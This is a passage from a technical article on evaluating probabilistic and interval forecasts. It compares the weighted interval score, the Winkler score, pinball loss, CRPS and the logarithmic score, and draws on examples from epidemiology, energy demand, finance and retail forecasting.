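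The WIS became prominent during the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States, asked teams for a median and 11 intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard for evaluating probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology.

The Hub's 23 quantiles are unevenly spaced because they include four extra ones in the tails, where losses are small. For the ideal forecaster on the cold evening, the expected WIS at the Hub's levels is 25.2 MW, 11% below the CRPS of 28.2 MW. Rankings by the two scores may differ much less. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models that forecast influenza in the United States in the 2016/17 season, and found that the scores agreed almost perfectly.

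Like the pinball loss, the WIS depends on how far each quantile was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. If the outcome is 190, far above both means, the WIS is 105.3 for the first forecast and 88.9 for the second, according to their 2022 correction. The second does better because its quantiles are closer to 190. The logarithmic score, which uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, ranks the first forecast higher because of its heavier tail.

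This difference appeared in the influenza data too. Two of the 26 models had fairly accurate centres but tails that were much too light. They did comparatively well on the WIS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

### Width, overprediction and underprediction

The WIS also splits into three parts. The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the penalty factor $2/\alpha_k$, so the penalties become plain distances. Writing $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the parts are

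$$\begin{aligned}
\text{width} &= \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\sum_{k}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}(u_k-l_k),\\
\text{overprediction} &= \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Bigl[\tfrac12(m-y)_+ +\sum_{k}(l_k-y)_+\Bigr],\\
\text{underprediction} &= \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Bigl[\tfrac12(y-m)_+ +\sum_{k}(y-u_k)_+\Bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Overprediction means the forecast was too high, so it applies when the outcome falls below the interval. The formula in *EpiFlow* swaps the labels overprediction and underprediction. Bosse's documentation calls the width part dispersion.

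On the cold evening, when demand was 1,130 MW, the ideal forecaster's WIS at the Hub's levels was 40.1 MW. Width contributed 10.7 MW and underprediction the other 29.4 MW. At most one of the underprediction and overprediction penalties can be above zero on a single evening, but both appear in an average over many evenings.

Splitting the score this way recovers some of the information lost in the total. The forecaster whose 90% interval was 20 MW too low has an expected Winkler score made up of 164 MW for width, 8 MW for overprediction and 51 MW for underprediction. For the one whose interval was 20 MW too high, the two penalties swap. The penalties differ much more clearly than the pinball losses at the two ends, which are 5.5 and 5.7 MW. The pinball losses are closer because each includes a share of the width as well as the penalty. When the interval is too low, its lower end is further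 from most outcomes, which raises the loss there and offsets much of the difference in penalties.

Bracher and colleagues use the split to compare two of the influenza models, one based on kernel density estimation and the other a standard seasonal time-series model. For forecasts one week ahead, the kernel model had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and the seasonal model 0.35. Their intervals had similar widths, so most of the gap came from penalties for misses. The kernel model's 80% intervals covered every outcome and the seasonal model's covered 88%, so the model with the better score had coverage further from 80%.

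Bracher and colleagues say that the width represents sharpness and the penalties represent calibration. The second description is only approximate, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast has penalties. For example, the ideal forecaster's 90% interval has an expected penalty of 21 MW on each side. A penalty indicates miscalibration only when it is larger or smaller than a correct forecast would produce. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* sensibly reports coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals alongside the three parts of the score.

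### Which intervals have a proper score

The Winkler score is proper for central intervals, but some forecasters prefer to issue the shortest interval that has the stated coverage. The two can be quite different when the outcome is skewed. If the density falls steadily from zero, the shortest 90% interval runs from zero to the 90th percentile, while the central one runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so leaves out the most likely values.

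Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, asked which kinds of interval are elicitable, meaning that they have a score whose expected value is lowest only for the correct interval. The central interval is elicitable because it is a pair of quantiles, and adding a proper score for each end gives a proper score for the interval. Of the many scores of this form, the Winkler score is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below symmetrically and stays the same when one adds a constant to every forecast and outcome.

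The shortest interval generally has no proper score. Brehmer and Gneiting show why with an example from Frongillo and Kash. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance of falling between 0 and 1, with all values in that range equally likely, and a 10% chance of falling between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. In a second distribution, the 90% is spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

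Now suppose the outcome comes from the second distribution with some small probability, and otherwise from the first. However small that probability is, the interval from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 90%, and the shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2. A proper score would then have to give 0 to 2 a better expected score than 0 to 1. It can't do this for every such mixture, because the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under the two distributions. If 0 to 1 does strictly better under the first distribution, it still does better when the second has a small enough weight.

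Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to other classes of distributions, including counts, but leave some cases open, such as mixtures of normal distributions. For a normal distribution, or any other symmetric distribution with a single peak, the shortest and central intervals are the same, so the problem doesn't arise.

They also considered the modal interval, the interval of a given length that is most likely to contain the outcome. It has essentially only one proper score, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Counting misses is therefore a proper way to compare intervals if everyone must use the same length.

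The Winkler score can give misleading rankings when applied to shortest intervals. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with 75% intervals for a skewed outcome between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports the shortest correct interval, which has a width of 0.13 and coverage of 75%. Another tries to report the central interval but places both ends too high, which gives a wider interval (0.19) with lower coverage (70%). The second interval still has the better expected Winkler score, 0.26 against 0.29, because its ends are closer to the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, which minimise the expected score.

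Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to issue full density forecasts instead of intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting recommend central intervals. Both approaches avoid the problem, as long as forecasters know in advance which quantiles the evaluator will score.

Rewarding short intervals with correct coverage for their own sake can also favour a worse forecast. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changes over time and compared 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for making 95% intervals. One method used the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each step. Another minimised the average width while keeping 95% coverage overall, which it achieved by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. Both had 95.0% coverage. The second method's intervals were narrower, averaging 3.79 against 4.00, but its average Winkler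 score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55, because the score penalised it for missing when uncertainty was greatest and a user would most need the interval.

For counts, several central intervals can be equally correct. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different intervals qualify as the central 80% interval, and all have an expected Winkler score of 3. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, so coverage above 80% is not evidence of a mistake here.

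### Cooke's objection

Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, argues that the Winkler score can treat equally good intervals differently. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The intervals from 0.05 to 0.95 and from 0.1 to 1 both have a width of 0.9 and contain the outcome 90% of the time, but their expected scores are 0.95 and 1.0, respectively.

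The arithmetic is right, but the expected Winkler score is lowest when an interval's ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the second interval's are the 10th and 100th. By the identity with pinball loss, each of these errors adds 0.025 to the expected score, which accounts for the whole difference. Askanazi and colleagues make the same general point, that a good interval forecast under the Winkler score is a good forecast of known, stated quantiles.

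Cooke could reasonably reply that a user may not care which quantiles the forecaster picks, as long as the interval contains the outcome 90% of the time. But Brehmer and Gneiting show that, in general, no proper score gives its best expected value to exactly the intervals that meet this requirement. Suppose interval A contains exactly 90% of outcomes under each of two distributions, while interval B contains more than 90% under one and less under the other. A must then have a better expected score than B under both distributions, and so under any mixture of them. But under some mixture B also contains exactly 90% of outcomes, so the two expected scores would have to be equal.

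A second objection is that an expert who could choose the level would choose a very low one. For the same uniform outcome, the central 80% interval has an expected score of 0.9 and the central 2% interval 0.51. Cooke adds that an expert who reports the single point 0.5 and claims a 40% chance of hitting it has an expected score of 0.83. That is better than the score of the honest 90% interval, although the point will almost never be exactly right.

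These comparisons use raw scores from different levels, which mean little when set side by side. At the 40% level, the correct interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.7, which is better than the single point's score at the same level. If the expert had to report a 90% interval, the single point would have an expected score of 5, as Cooke acknowledges. The objection is a good reason for the evaluator to fix the level in advance.

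An evaluator can also choose quantiles that are not symmetric. The general version of the score that Askanazi and colleagues describe has a penalty factor $\lambda_l$ for misses below the interval and $\lambda_u$ for misses above it. The best interval runs from the quantile at level $1/\lambda_l$ to the quantile at level $1-1/\lambda_u$. A utility that worries more about shortages than about idle capacity could set $\lambda_l = 12.5$ and $\lambda_u = 50$. The best interval would then run from the 8th to the 98th percentile, which still has 90% coverage but leaves only a 2% chance of demand above its upper end.

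## Whether the scores measure sharpness, accuracy or both

Energy papers disagree about what pinball loss and the Winkler score measure. Baviera and Messuti (2020), in *Daily Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Power Consumption in North-East England*, treat both as measures of sharpness and check reliability separately. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) describes pinball loss as a convenient way to assess reliability and sharpness together. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) lists average pinball loss next to interval width as a measure of sharpness, but says that the Winkler score combines sharpness with reliability. These two statements can't both be right, because the Winkler score is a constant multiple of the sum of two pinball losses.

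Under the statistical definition, sharpness depends only on the forecasts. The pinball loss and the Winkler score also depend on the outcome, so neither can measure sharpness alone. A single forecast percentile has a pinball loss even though it has no width and so can't be sharp or blunt.

In a simulation by Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, the Winkler score varied widely between equally sharp forecasts. They drew 1,000 outcomes from the model behind the utility example, with 50 MW as the unit. Three of the forecasters issued 90% intervals that were all 3.29 wide. The ideal forecaster had an average score of 4.23 and coverage of 88%. A forecaster who shifted the correct interval up or down by 1 at random scored 6.55, with 73% coverage. One who reversed the effect of the weather, and so predicted low demand on cold evenings,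 scored 14.55, with 56% coverage.

### Where the looser usage may come from

For details of their evaluation methods, Baviera and Messuti refer readers to Nowotarski and Weron's (2016) review, *Recent advances in electricity price forecasting*. Its guidelines are in line with the principle of "maximizing sharpness subject to reliability", which statisticians also use.

A later review by Maciejowska, Weron and colleagues suggests how the two usages could have become confused. They call the width of a prediction interval a good measure of sharpness. They then introduce proper scores, including pinball loss, as a more elaborate approach, and add that these scores assess reliability and sharpness together. A reader who missed that last remark could easily conclude that pinball loss is a refined measure of sharpness.

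How a paper describes the score matters most when it reports only the score. *Smooth Pinball Neural Network for Probabilistic Forecasting of Wind Power* (2017) notes that the interval score cannot show how much reliability and sharpness each contribute to it, and uses separate measures for them.

### When narrower intervals score better

The looser usage is partly right, because if outcomes are normally distributed and a 90% interval is correct, its expected Winkler score is always 1.25 times its width. In the utility example, the climatological forecaster's wider intervals have an expected score of 292 MW, against 206 MW for the ideal forecaster's, so the two forecasters rank the same by width as by score.

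With other distributions, a wider interval can have the better score even if both forecasters are calibrated. Suppose the error in forecasting demand is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 MW on 96% of evenings, but storms raise this to 100 MW on the other 4%. A forecaster who can't foresee storms could issue the same 90% interval every evening, and it would need to be only 3.7 MW wide. It would miss on nearly every stormy evening, but a calibrated 90% interval can miss on 10% of evenings.

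A forecaster who can foresee storms would issue an interval of 3.3 MW on calm evenings and 329 MW on stormy ones, for an average of 16.3 MW. Both forecasters have 90% coverage. The one who foresees storms issues much wider intervals on average but has a lower expected Winkler score, 20 MW against 67 MW, because the other incurs large penalties on stormy evenings.

### Three intervals with the same coverage

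Narrow intervals can also lose because their coverage is right only on average, as in the simulation by Gneiting and Raftery described earlier. In their series, each value determines the uncertainty of the next:

$$X_{t+1}=\tfrac12X_t+\bigl(1+\tfrac12X_t\bigr)\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal errors. Once $X_t$ is known, the next value has a normal distribution with mean $\tfrac12X_t$ and standard deviation $s=|1+\tfrac12X_t|$. After a value of 0, $s$ is 1, and after a value of 6, it is 4.

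The tests covered three kinds of interval: those between the true percentiles, those with the smallest average width, and a fixed interval whose ends come from the long-run distribution. Kabaila and He had studied all three in 2001.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True percentiles | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Fixed | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

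The scores in the technical report appear to be twice what the Winkler formula gives. A correct 95% interval for a normal outcome has an expected score of 1.19 times its width, which is about 4.8 for an average width of 4.00. Halving all three scores gives about 4.8, 8.0 and 5.3 and leaves the ranking unchanged. On this scale, the narrowest intervals scored 0.2 lower than the true percentiles for width, but 0.8 higher for penalties.

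To see why, consider how much width it takes to increase coverage. Raising coverage from 95% to 96% adds 0.09 to the width when $s$ is 0.5, but 0.75 when $s$ is 4. A forecaster who needs 95% coverage only on average can therefore save width by covering more outcomes when uncertainty is low and fewer when it is high. The best way to do this is to extend the interval on each side of the mean by

$$s\sqrt{2\ln(7.36/s)},$$

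and to issue a single point whenever $s$ is above 7.36.

When $s$ is 0.5, this interval is 2.3 wide, compared with 2.0 for the true percentiles, and its coverage is 98%. When $s$ is 4, the interval is 8.8 wide, compared with 15.7, and its coverage falls to 73%.

These extra misses happen when outcomes vary most, so many of them fall far outside the interval and carry large penalties. When $s$ is 4, the interval is 6.8 narrower than the one between the true percentiles, but its expected penalty is 18.7 higher. Its expected score is therefore 30.6, against 18.7 for the true percentiles. It also scores slightly worse when $s$ is 0.5, at 2.46 against 2.34, because the extra width adds more to the score than the reduction in penalties subtracts.

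The narrowest intervals pass an overall coverage check but fail the stricter condition of autocalibration. Allen and colleagues call an interval forecast autocalibrated if, whenever the forecaster issues a particular interval, its ends are the correct percentiles of the outcomes that follow. The true percentiles and the fixed interval both meet this condition, and the narrower of the two has the better score. Even when all the intervals have the right overall coverage, the Winkler score may not rank them by sharpness.

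### Splitting pinball loss into three terms

Since a score combines calibration with other qualities, it would be useful to separate them. Maciejowska and colleagues attach labels to two parts of the CRPS, the score for whole distributions:

$$\text{CRPS}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}_{\text{“reliability”}}-\underbrace{\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}_{\text{“lack of sharpness”}},$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and $y$ is the outcome. The first label is misleading. In the utility example, the "reliability" term averages 56.4 MW for the ideal forecaster and 44.6 MW for the overconfident one, whose 90% intervals miss 41% of outcomes. A lower value would normally mean better reliability, but here it is lower partly because the overconfident forecaster's distribution is narrower.

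In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2022) split the score more informatively into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Allen and colleagues trace such decompositions to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1973), and note that Bentzien and Friederichs (2014) applied one to pinball loss. Gneiting and others (2023) applied the newer decomposition to quantile forecasts.

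For pinball loss at one percentile, the decomposition compares the forecast with two alternatives. The recalibrated forecast replaces each forecast quantile with the true quantile of the outcomes that follow it. The constant forecast is the same quantile of all outcomes, issued every time. If $\bar L$, $\bar L_{\text{rec}}$ and $\bar L_{\text{const}}$ are the average losses of the original, recalibrated and constant forecasts, then

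$$\bar L=\underbrace{(\bar L-\bar L_{\text{rec}})}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{(\bar L_{\text{const}}-\bar L_{\text{rec}})}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar L_{\text{const}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on the constant forecast, so higher discrimination lowers the loss. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster.

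The overconfident forecaster's 90th percentile is always 32 MW above the average demand for that evening's weather, when it should be 64 MW above. Its expected loss is 11.1 MW. Adding the missing 32 MW lowers the loss to 8.8 MW, so miscalibration is 2.3 MW. The 90th percentile of demand over all evenings is 1,091 MW, and a forecaster who always issued this number would have an expected loss of 12.4 MW, which is the uncertainty. Discrimination is 12.4 − 8.8 = 3.6 MW. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty gives the original loss, 2.3 − 3.6 + 12.4 = 11.1 MW.

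The table adds a stubborn forecaster, who every evening issues the same normal distribution, with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 5 MW. Uncertainty is 12.4 MW throughout the table.

| Forecaster | 90% interval width | Loss at 90th percentile | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 164 MW | 8.8 MW | 0 | 3.6 MW |
| Climatological | 233 MW | 12.4 MW | 0 | 0 |
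| Overconfident | 82 MW | 11.1 MW | 2.3 MW | 3.6 MW |
| Stubborn | 16 MW | 25.8 MW | 13.4 MW | 0 |

Gneiting and Resin also subtract miscalibration from discrimination and divide the difference by uncertainty. For pinball loss, this gives the skill score relative to the constant forecast, which is 29% for the ideal forecaster and 11% for the overconfident one.

### Discrimination and sharpness

Discrimination measures how well a forecaster distinguishes occasions with high outcomes from those with low ones. The stubborn forecaster is by far the sharpest in the table but has no discrimination, because the forecast never changes. The ideal and overconfident forecasters have equal discrimination because they have the same information about the weather, although the overconfident forecaster's intervals are half as wide. Recalibration corrects the stated width, so it doesn't affect discrimination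 here.

Energy papers also use a related term, resolution, which Maciejowska and colleagues define as how much the forecast distribution varies over time. They say that it is equivalent to sharpness when reliability is perfect. But a forecaster could vary the distribution at random each evening and achieve no discrimination, so an evaluator also needs the outcomes to measure discrimination.

The evaluator also has to estimate the recalibrated forecast, which is difficult when each forecast value occurs only once. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which assumes that a higher forecast never goes with a lower true quantile. The method guarantees that estimated miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, but it can hide information. In the simulation by Allen and colleagues, the forecaster who reversed the effect of the weather had zero discrimination, although anyone who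 noticed the mistake could have corrected the forecasts and made them excellent.

Allen and colleagues extended the decomposition to the Winkler score and applied it to eight machine-learning and regression methods on three datasets. Every method had roughly the right overall coverage, but all were miscalibrated to some degree. On the smallest dataset, which concerned student achievement in Tennessee, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most methods, so a constant interval would have scored better than those methods did.

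That comparison with a constant interval doesn't depend on the recalibration, but the sizes of the two terms do. The Tennessee data had 433 test cases, and Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500. Even their ideal forecaster showed some miscalibration in a sample of 1,000, so a small positive miscalibration term is weak evidence that a forecast is miscalibrated.

### Testing whether the terms differ

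Elliott and Timmermann complained in 2016 that nobody had an objective way to judge whether terms like these were large or small. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides tests of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination by more than chance would explain. Dimitriadis and Puke recalibrate each forecast $q$ with a straight line, $a+bq$, choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise the same loss used for evaluation. The best line has $a=0$ and $b=1$ if the forecast is already calibrated, and is flat if the forecast contains no useful information.

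A straight line is less flexible than isotonic regression but less likely to fit noise. It can also slope downwards, so a forecast that consistently moves in the wrong direction gets credit for discrimination.

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the method to forecasts of the 1st percentile of daily returns on US stock-index futures, over 3,617 trading days from 2008 to 2021. Banks use this percentile to estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. Of the three methods compared, the historical method takes the 1st percentile of returns over the previous 250 days. The other two are models that estimate current volatility, one from daily returns and the other from price movements within each day. Uncertainty was 5.58 in the paper's units.

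| Method | Miss rate (target 1%) | Pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 1.3% | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Daily volatility | 1.8% | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Within-day volatility | 2.3% | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |

The historical method has the best miss rate but the worst pinball loss. At the 5% significance level, it passes four of seven standard calibration tests, while the two volatility models fail all seven. A regulator who looked only at calibration would therefore prefer the historical method, although it is slow to respond when markets become dangerous. Dimitriadis and Puke consider this a potentially serious shortcoming of current banking rules. The volatility models discriminate so much better that their overall loss is lower despite their poorer calibration. However, their miss rates are too high, so a bank that used them without recalibration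 would underestimate its risk.

Testing the terms separately can also reveal differences that the total score hides. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional forecasters' predictions of US inflation with those of consumers over 154 quarters, using squared error instead of pinball loss. The total scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.284), but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037). Calibration was similar.

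The tests are less dependable in the tails. In simulations with 500 observations, they became less likely to detect real differences as the percentile became more extreme. At the 1st percentile, the discrimination test also found differences too often when there were none, though less often in larger samples.

### Choosing a measure

A decomposition needs a fairly long record, but anyone who has the forecasts and outcomes can calculate the four basic measures.

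| Measure | Needs outcomes? | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | No | How sharp are the forecasts? |
| Coverage | Yes | Does the interval contain the outcome as often as it should, on average? |
| Pinball loss | Yes | How accurate is the forecast at this percentile? |
| Winkler score | Yes | How accurate are the two ends of the interval, taken together? |

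## How each score weighs forecasts that are too narrow against forecasts that are too wide

Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so whether a forecaster whose intervals are too narrow ranks above one whose intervals are too wide depends on the score. For the Winkler score, it also depends on the level of the interval.

### Three forecasts of the same outcome

Suppose the outcome $Y$ is standard normal, and three forecasters each issue a normal distribution with the correct mean of 0. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct one has 1 and the wide one has 2. A forecast with standard deviation $s$ has the quantile $q=s\,z_\tau$ at level $\tau$, where $z_\tau$ is the true quantile.

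Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ for its density. For a normal outcome, the expected pinball loss from earlier works out as

$$R_\tau(q)=\varphi(q)+q\,\bigl(\Phi(q)-\tau\bigr).$$

For a central interval from $-c$ to $c$, the expected Winkler score is the width plus two equal penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_\alpha=2c+\frac{4}{\alpha}\Bigl[\varphi(c)-c\,\bigl(1-\Phi(c)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

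The term in square brackets is the average distance by which $Y$ exceeds $c$, counting zero when it doesn't. For the narrow forecast's 95% interval, $c$ is 0.98, so the width is 1.96. The bracketed term is 0.0865, and multiplying it by 80 gives a penalty of 6.92, so the score is 8.88. The wide forecast's interval has a width of 7.84 and almost no penalty, so its score is about 7.84.

The average pinball loss is half the CRPS, which is $\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$ for independent draws $X$ and $X'$ from the forecast. Both differences are normal, with variances $1+s^2$ and $2s^2$, so the average loss over all percentiles is

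$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right).$$

| | Narrow ($s=0.5$) | Correct ($s=1$) | Wide ($s=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 50% interval | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 67% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 50% Winkler score | 2.70 | 2.54 | 3.03 |
| 90% Winkler score | 6.27 | 4.13 | 6.58 |
| 95% Winkler score | 8.88 | 4.68 | 7.84 |
| Average pinball loss | 0.305 | 0.282 | 0.328 |

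The correct forecast scores best on every measure, as it must. The average pinball loss and the 50% and 90% Winkler scores rank the narrow forecast ahead of the wide one, but the 95% Winkler score reverses that order. Two studies could therefore rank the same two forecasters differently, even with the same outcomes and scoring formula, if one reported 90% intervals and the other reported 95% intervals.

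### Which percentiles cause the reversal

The expected pinball losses at individual percentiles show where the order changes. The lower half of the distribution mirrors the upper half.

| Percentile | Narrow | Correct | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 75th | 0.337 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| 90th | 0.222 | 0.175 | 0.258 |
| 95th | 0.157 | 0.103 | 0.165 |
| 97.5th | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.098 |
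| 99th | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.047 |

The two forecasts have the same loss at the median. Above it, the narrow one has the lower loss until about the 96th percentile, where both have a loss of 0.140. Among the 99 percentiles that energy forecasters usually score, the wide forecast does better only at the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 97th, 98th and 99th. Its total advantage at those six is about 4% of its total disadvantage at the others. The narrow forecast also has the better Winkler score until the interval widens to the 4th and 96th percentiles, which is a nominal level of 92%.

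Near the centre, the narrow forecast scores better because its quantiles are closer to the true ones. At the 75th percentile, the true value is 0.67, the narrow forecast gives 0.34 and the wide one gives 1.35, so the wide forecast's error is twice as large. The penalty for a small error grows with the square of the error, so the wide forecast is penalised more.

Far out in the tail, the direction of a quantile's error affects the expected loss more than the size of the error does. The expected loss changes at the rate $\Phi(q)-\tau$ as $q$ moves. Above the true 99th percentile this rate cannot exceed 0.01, because only 1% of outcomes lie there, so even a quantile that is much too high adds little loss. Below that point, the loss soon rises much faster as $q$ falls. The wide forecast's 99th percentile is too high by 2.33, and its expected loss is 0.020 more than that of the correct percentile.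 The narrow forecast's is too low by only 1.16, but its expected loss is 0.045 more.

An average over all percentiles gives these tail errors little weight, in real forecasts too. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) compares two density forecasts of electricity load with CRPS values of 285 and 281 MW. The improvement is 1.2% overall but 14% at the 1st percentile. A reader who saw only the CRPS might reasonably decide that the better model wasn't worth the extra work.

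### Halving the spread against doubling it

The average pinball loss also favours the narrow forecast for distributions other than the normal. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the CRPS always favours understating the scale of a distribution over overstating it by the same factor. This holds for an outcome distribution of any shape, including a skewed one, provided the forecast has the same shape and differs only in scale.

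The proof takes two steps. If the true distribution is $G$, the excess expected CRPS of a forecast $F$ is

$$d(F,G)=\int\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2dx.$$

Swapping the two distributions leaves this unchanged, and stretching both by a factor $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\sigma$. Let $G_\sigma$ be the true distribution stretched by $\sigma>1$. Then

$$d(G_\sigma,G)=d(G,G_\sigma)=\sigma\,d(G_{1/\sigma},G).$$

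Overstating the scale by a factor of $\sigma$ therefore raises the average pinball loss by exactly $\sigma$ times as much as understating it by the same factor. In the example, the average loss is higher than the correct forecast's by 0.0458 for the wide forecast and 0.0229 for the narrow one, a ratio of 2.

The result depends on measuring errors in the standard deviation by ratio. Measured by difference, the counterpart of a standard deviation of 0.5 is 1.5, and that forecast has an average loss of 0.296, lower than the narrow forecast's 0.305. The two losses are equal when the wide forecast's standard deviation is 1.66, so halving the true standard deviation gives the same loss as overstating it by about two-thirds. The CRPS therefore does not always penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence.

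The logarithmic score, by contrast, usually penalises a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. Written as a penalty, it is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, and its expected value is 2.23 for the narrow forecast, 1.42 for the correct one and 1.74 for the wide one. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it favours overstating the scale over understating it for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, among others. The preference reverses for the inverse gamma distribution, and for the Cauchy distribution the score penalises the two errors equally.

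The earlier paper *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) reached a different conclusion about the CRPS. It found that the logarithmic score penalises erring towards more uncertainty less than erring towards less, while the CRPS penalises both equally. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Machete compared a forecast whose density differs from the truth by some function with one that differs by the same function with its sign reversed. The excess CRPS depends on the squared difference, so it is the same for both forecasts. Halving and doubling a standard deviation don't produce equal and opposite errors, so the CRPS can penalise them differently.

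### Whether forecasters should shade their forecasts

Under the CRPS, a forecaster who is unsure of the true spread can do better by reporting a slightly wide distribution than a slightly narrow one. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and the forecaster must issue a single normal distribution. The best standard deviation under the CRPS is 1.15, a little above 1, which would be off by a factor of two in either case. Under the logarithmic score, the best is 1.46.

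This happens because losses are larger in absolute terms when the true distribution is the wider one, so a forecaster benefits from reducing them even at the expense of some accuracy in the other case. Buchweitz and colleagues prove a similar result for exponential outcomes. The CRPS can therefore rank a narrow forecast above a wide one and still give an uncertain forecaster a reason to widen.

Adding an explicit reward for narrowness is more dangerous. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) notes that statistical corrections to weather forecasts tend to improve the CRPS and coverage but also to widen the intervals. It proposes training the correction on the CRPS plus a multiple of the interval width, and tests this on temperature forecasts.

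Adding a width penalty to the CRPS makes the score improper. At the correct spread, narrowing the forecast slightly barely changes the expected CRPS but immediately lowers the penalty, so the forecast with the best expected score is always narrower than the true distribution. For a standard normal outcome, adding 0.05 times the width of the 90% interval moves the best standard deviation from 1 to 0.58, and the interval's coverage falls from 90% to 66%. The penalty might still help a model whose forecasts would otherwise be too wide, but an evaluator should judge the result with an unmodified score.

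### Rankings of real forecasters

Buchweitz and colleagues tested whether these preferences affect rankings in practice. Their first dataset was the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. They took ten forecasters that had scored well in an earlier evaluation, ranked them on every combination of state, date and horizon, and averaged the ranks. They did this once with the logarithmic score and once with the CRPS.

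They also ranked the forecasters by the variance of their forecasts. The four with the highest variance ranked an average of 2 places higher on the logarithmic score than on the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the lowest variance ranked an average of 1.75 places higher on the CRPS than on the logarithmic score, and again none ranked lower. For example, OliverWyman-Navigator, in the high-variance group, was fourth on the logarithmic score and eighth on the CRPS, while SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, in the low-variance group, was sixth on the logarithmic score and second on the CRPS.

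These are large moves in a list of ten, in the direction the theory predicts. They don't show which forecasters misjudged their uncertainty, since a forecaster with high variance may have been right to be that uncertain. The Hub also collects quantiles, not densities, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to fill in the density between the quantiles and attach exponential tails. When deaths fell far outside a forecast, the logarithmic score depended partly on the tails they chose.

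The second dataset came from a retail forecasting contest, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) describe in *The M5 uncertainty competition*. Almost 900 teams competed to forecast the distributions of 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, submitting nine quantiles for each series. The organisers published the forecasts of the best 50 teams. Among the top teams, those whose forecasts had high variance again ranked better on the logarithmic score, and those whose forecasts had low variance ranked better on the CRPS. The organisers had selected the 50 using a weighted and scaled pinball loss, which may have excluded some teams with wide forecasts from the comparison.

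A third test, on climate models, comes closer to isolating the effect of spread. Buchweitz and colleagues compared 30 models' simulated maximum summer temperatures for 1950 to 2014 with observations at 3,055 locations. They estimated a distribution for each model and for the observations, then shifted each model's distribution to match the observed mean. Wherever a model's spread was too large, they replaced it with one too small by the same factor, and the average excess CRPS fell for all 30 models. Where the spread was too small, they made the opposite change, and the logarithmic score improved for all 30.

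### A test with trading profits

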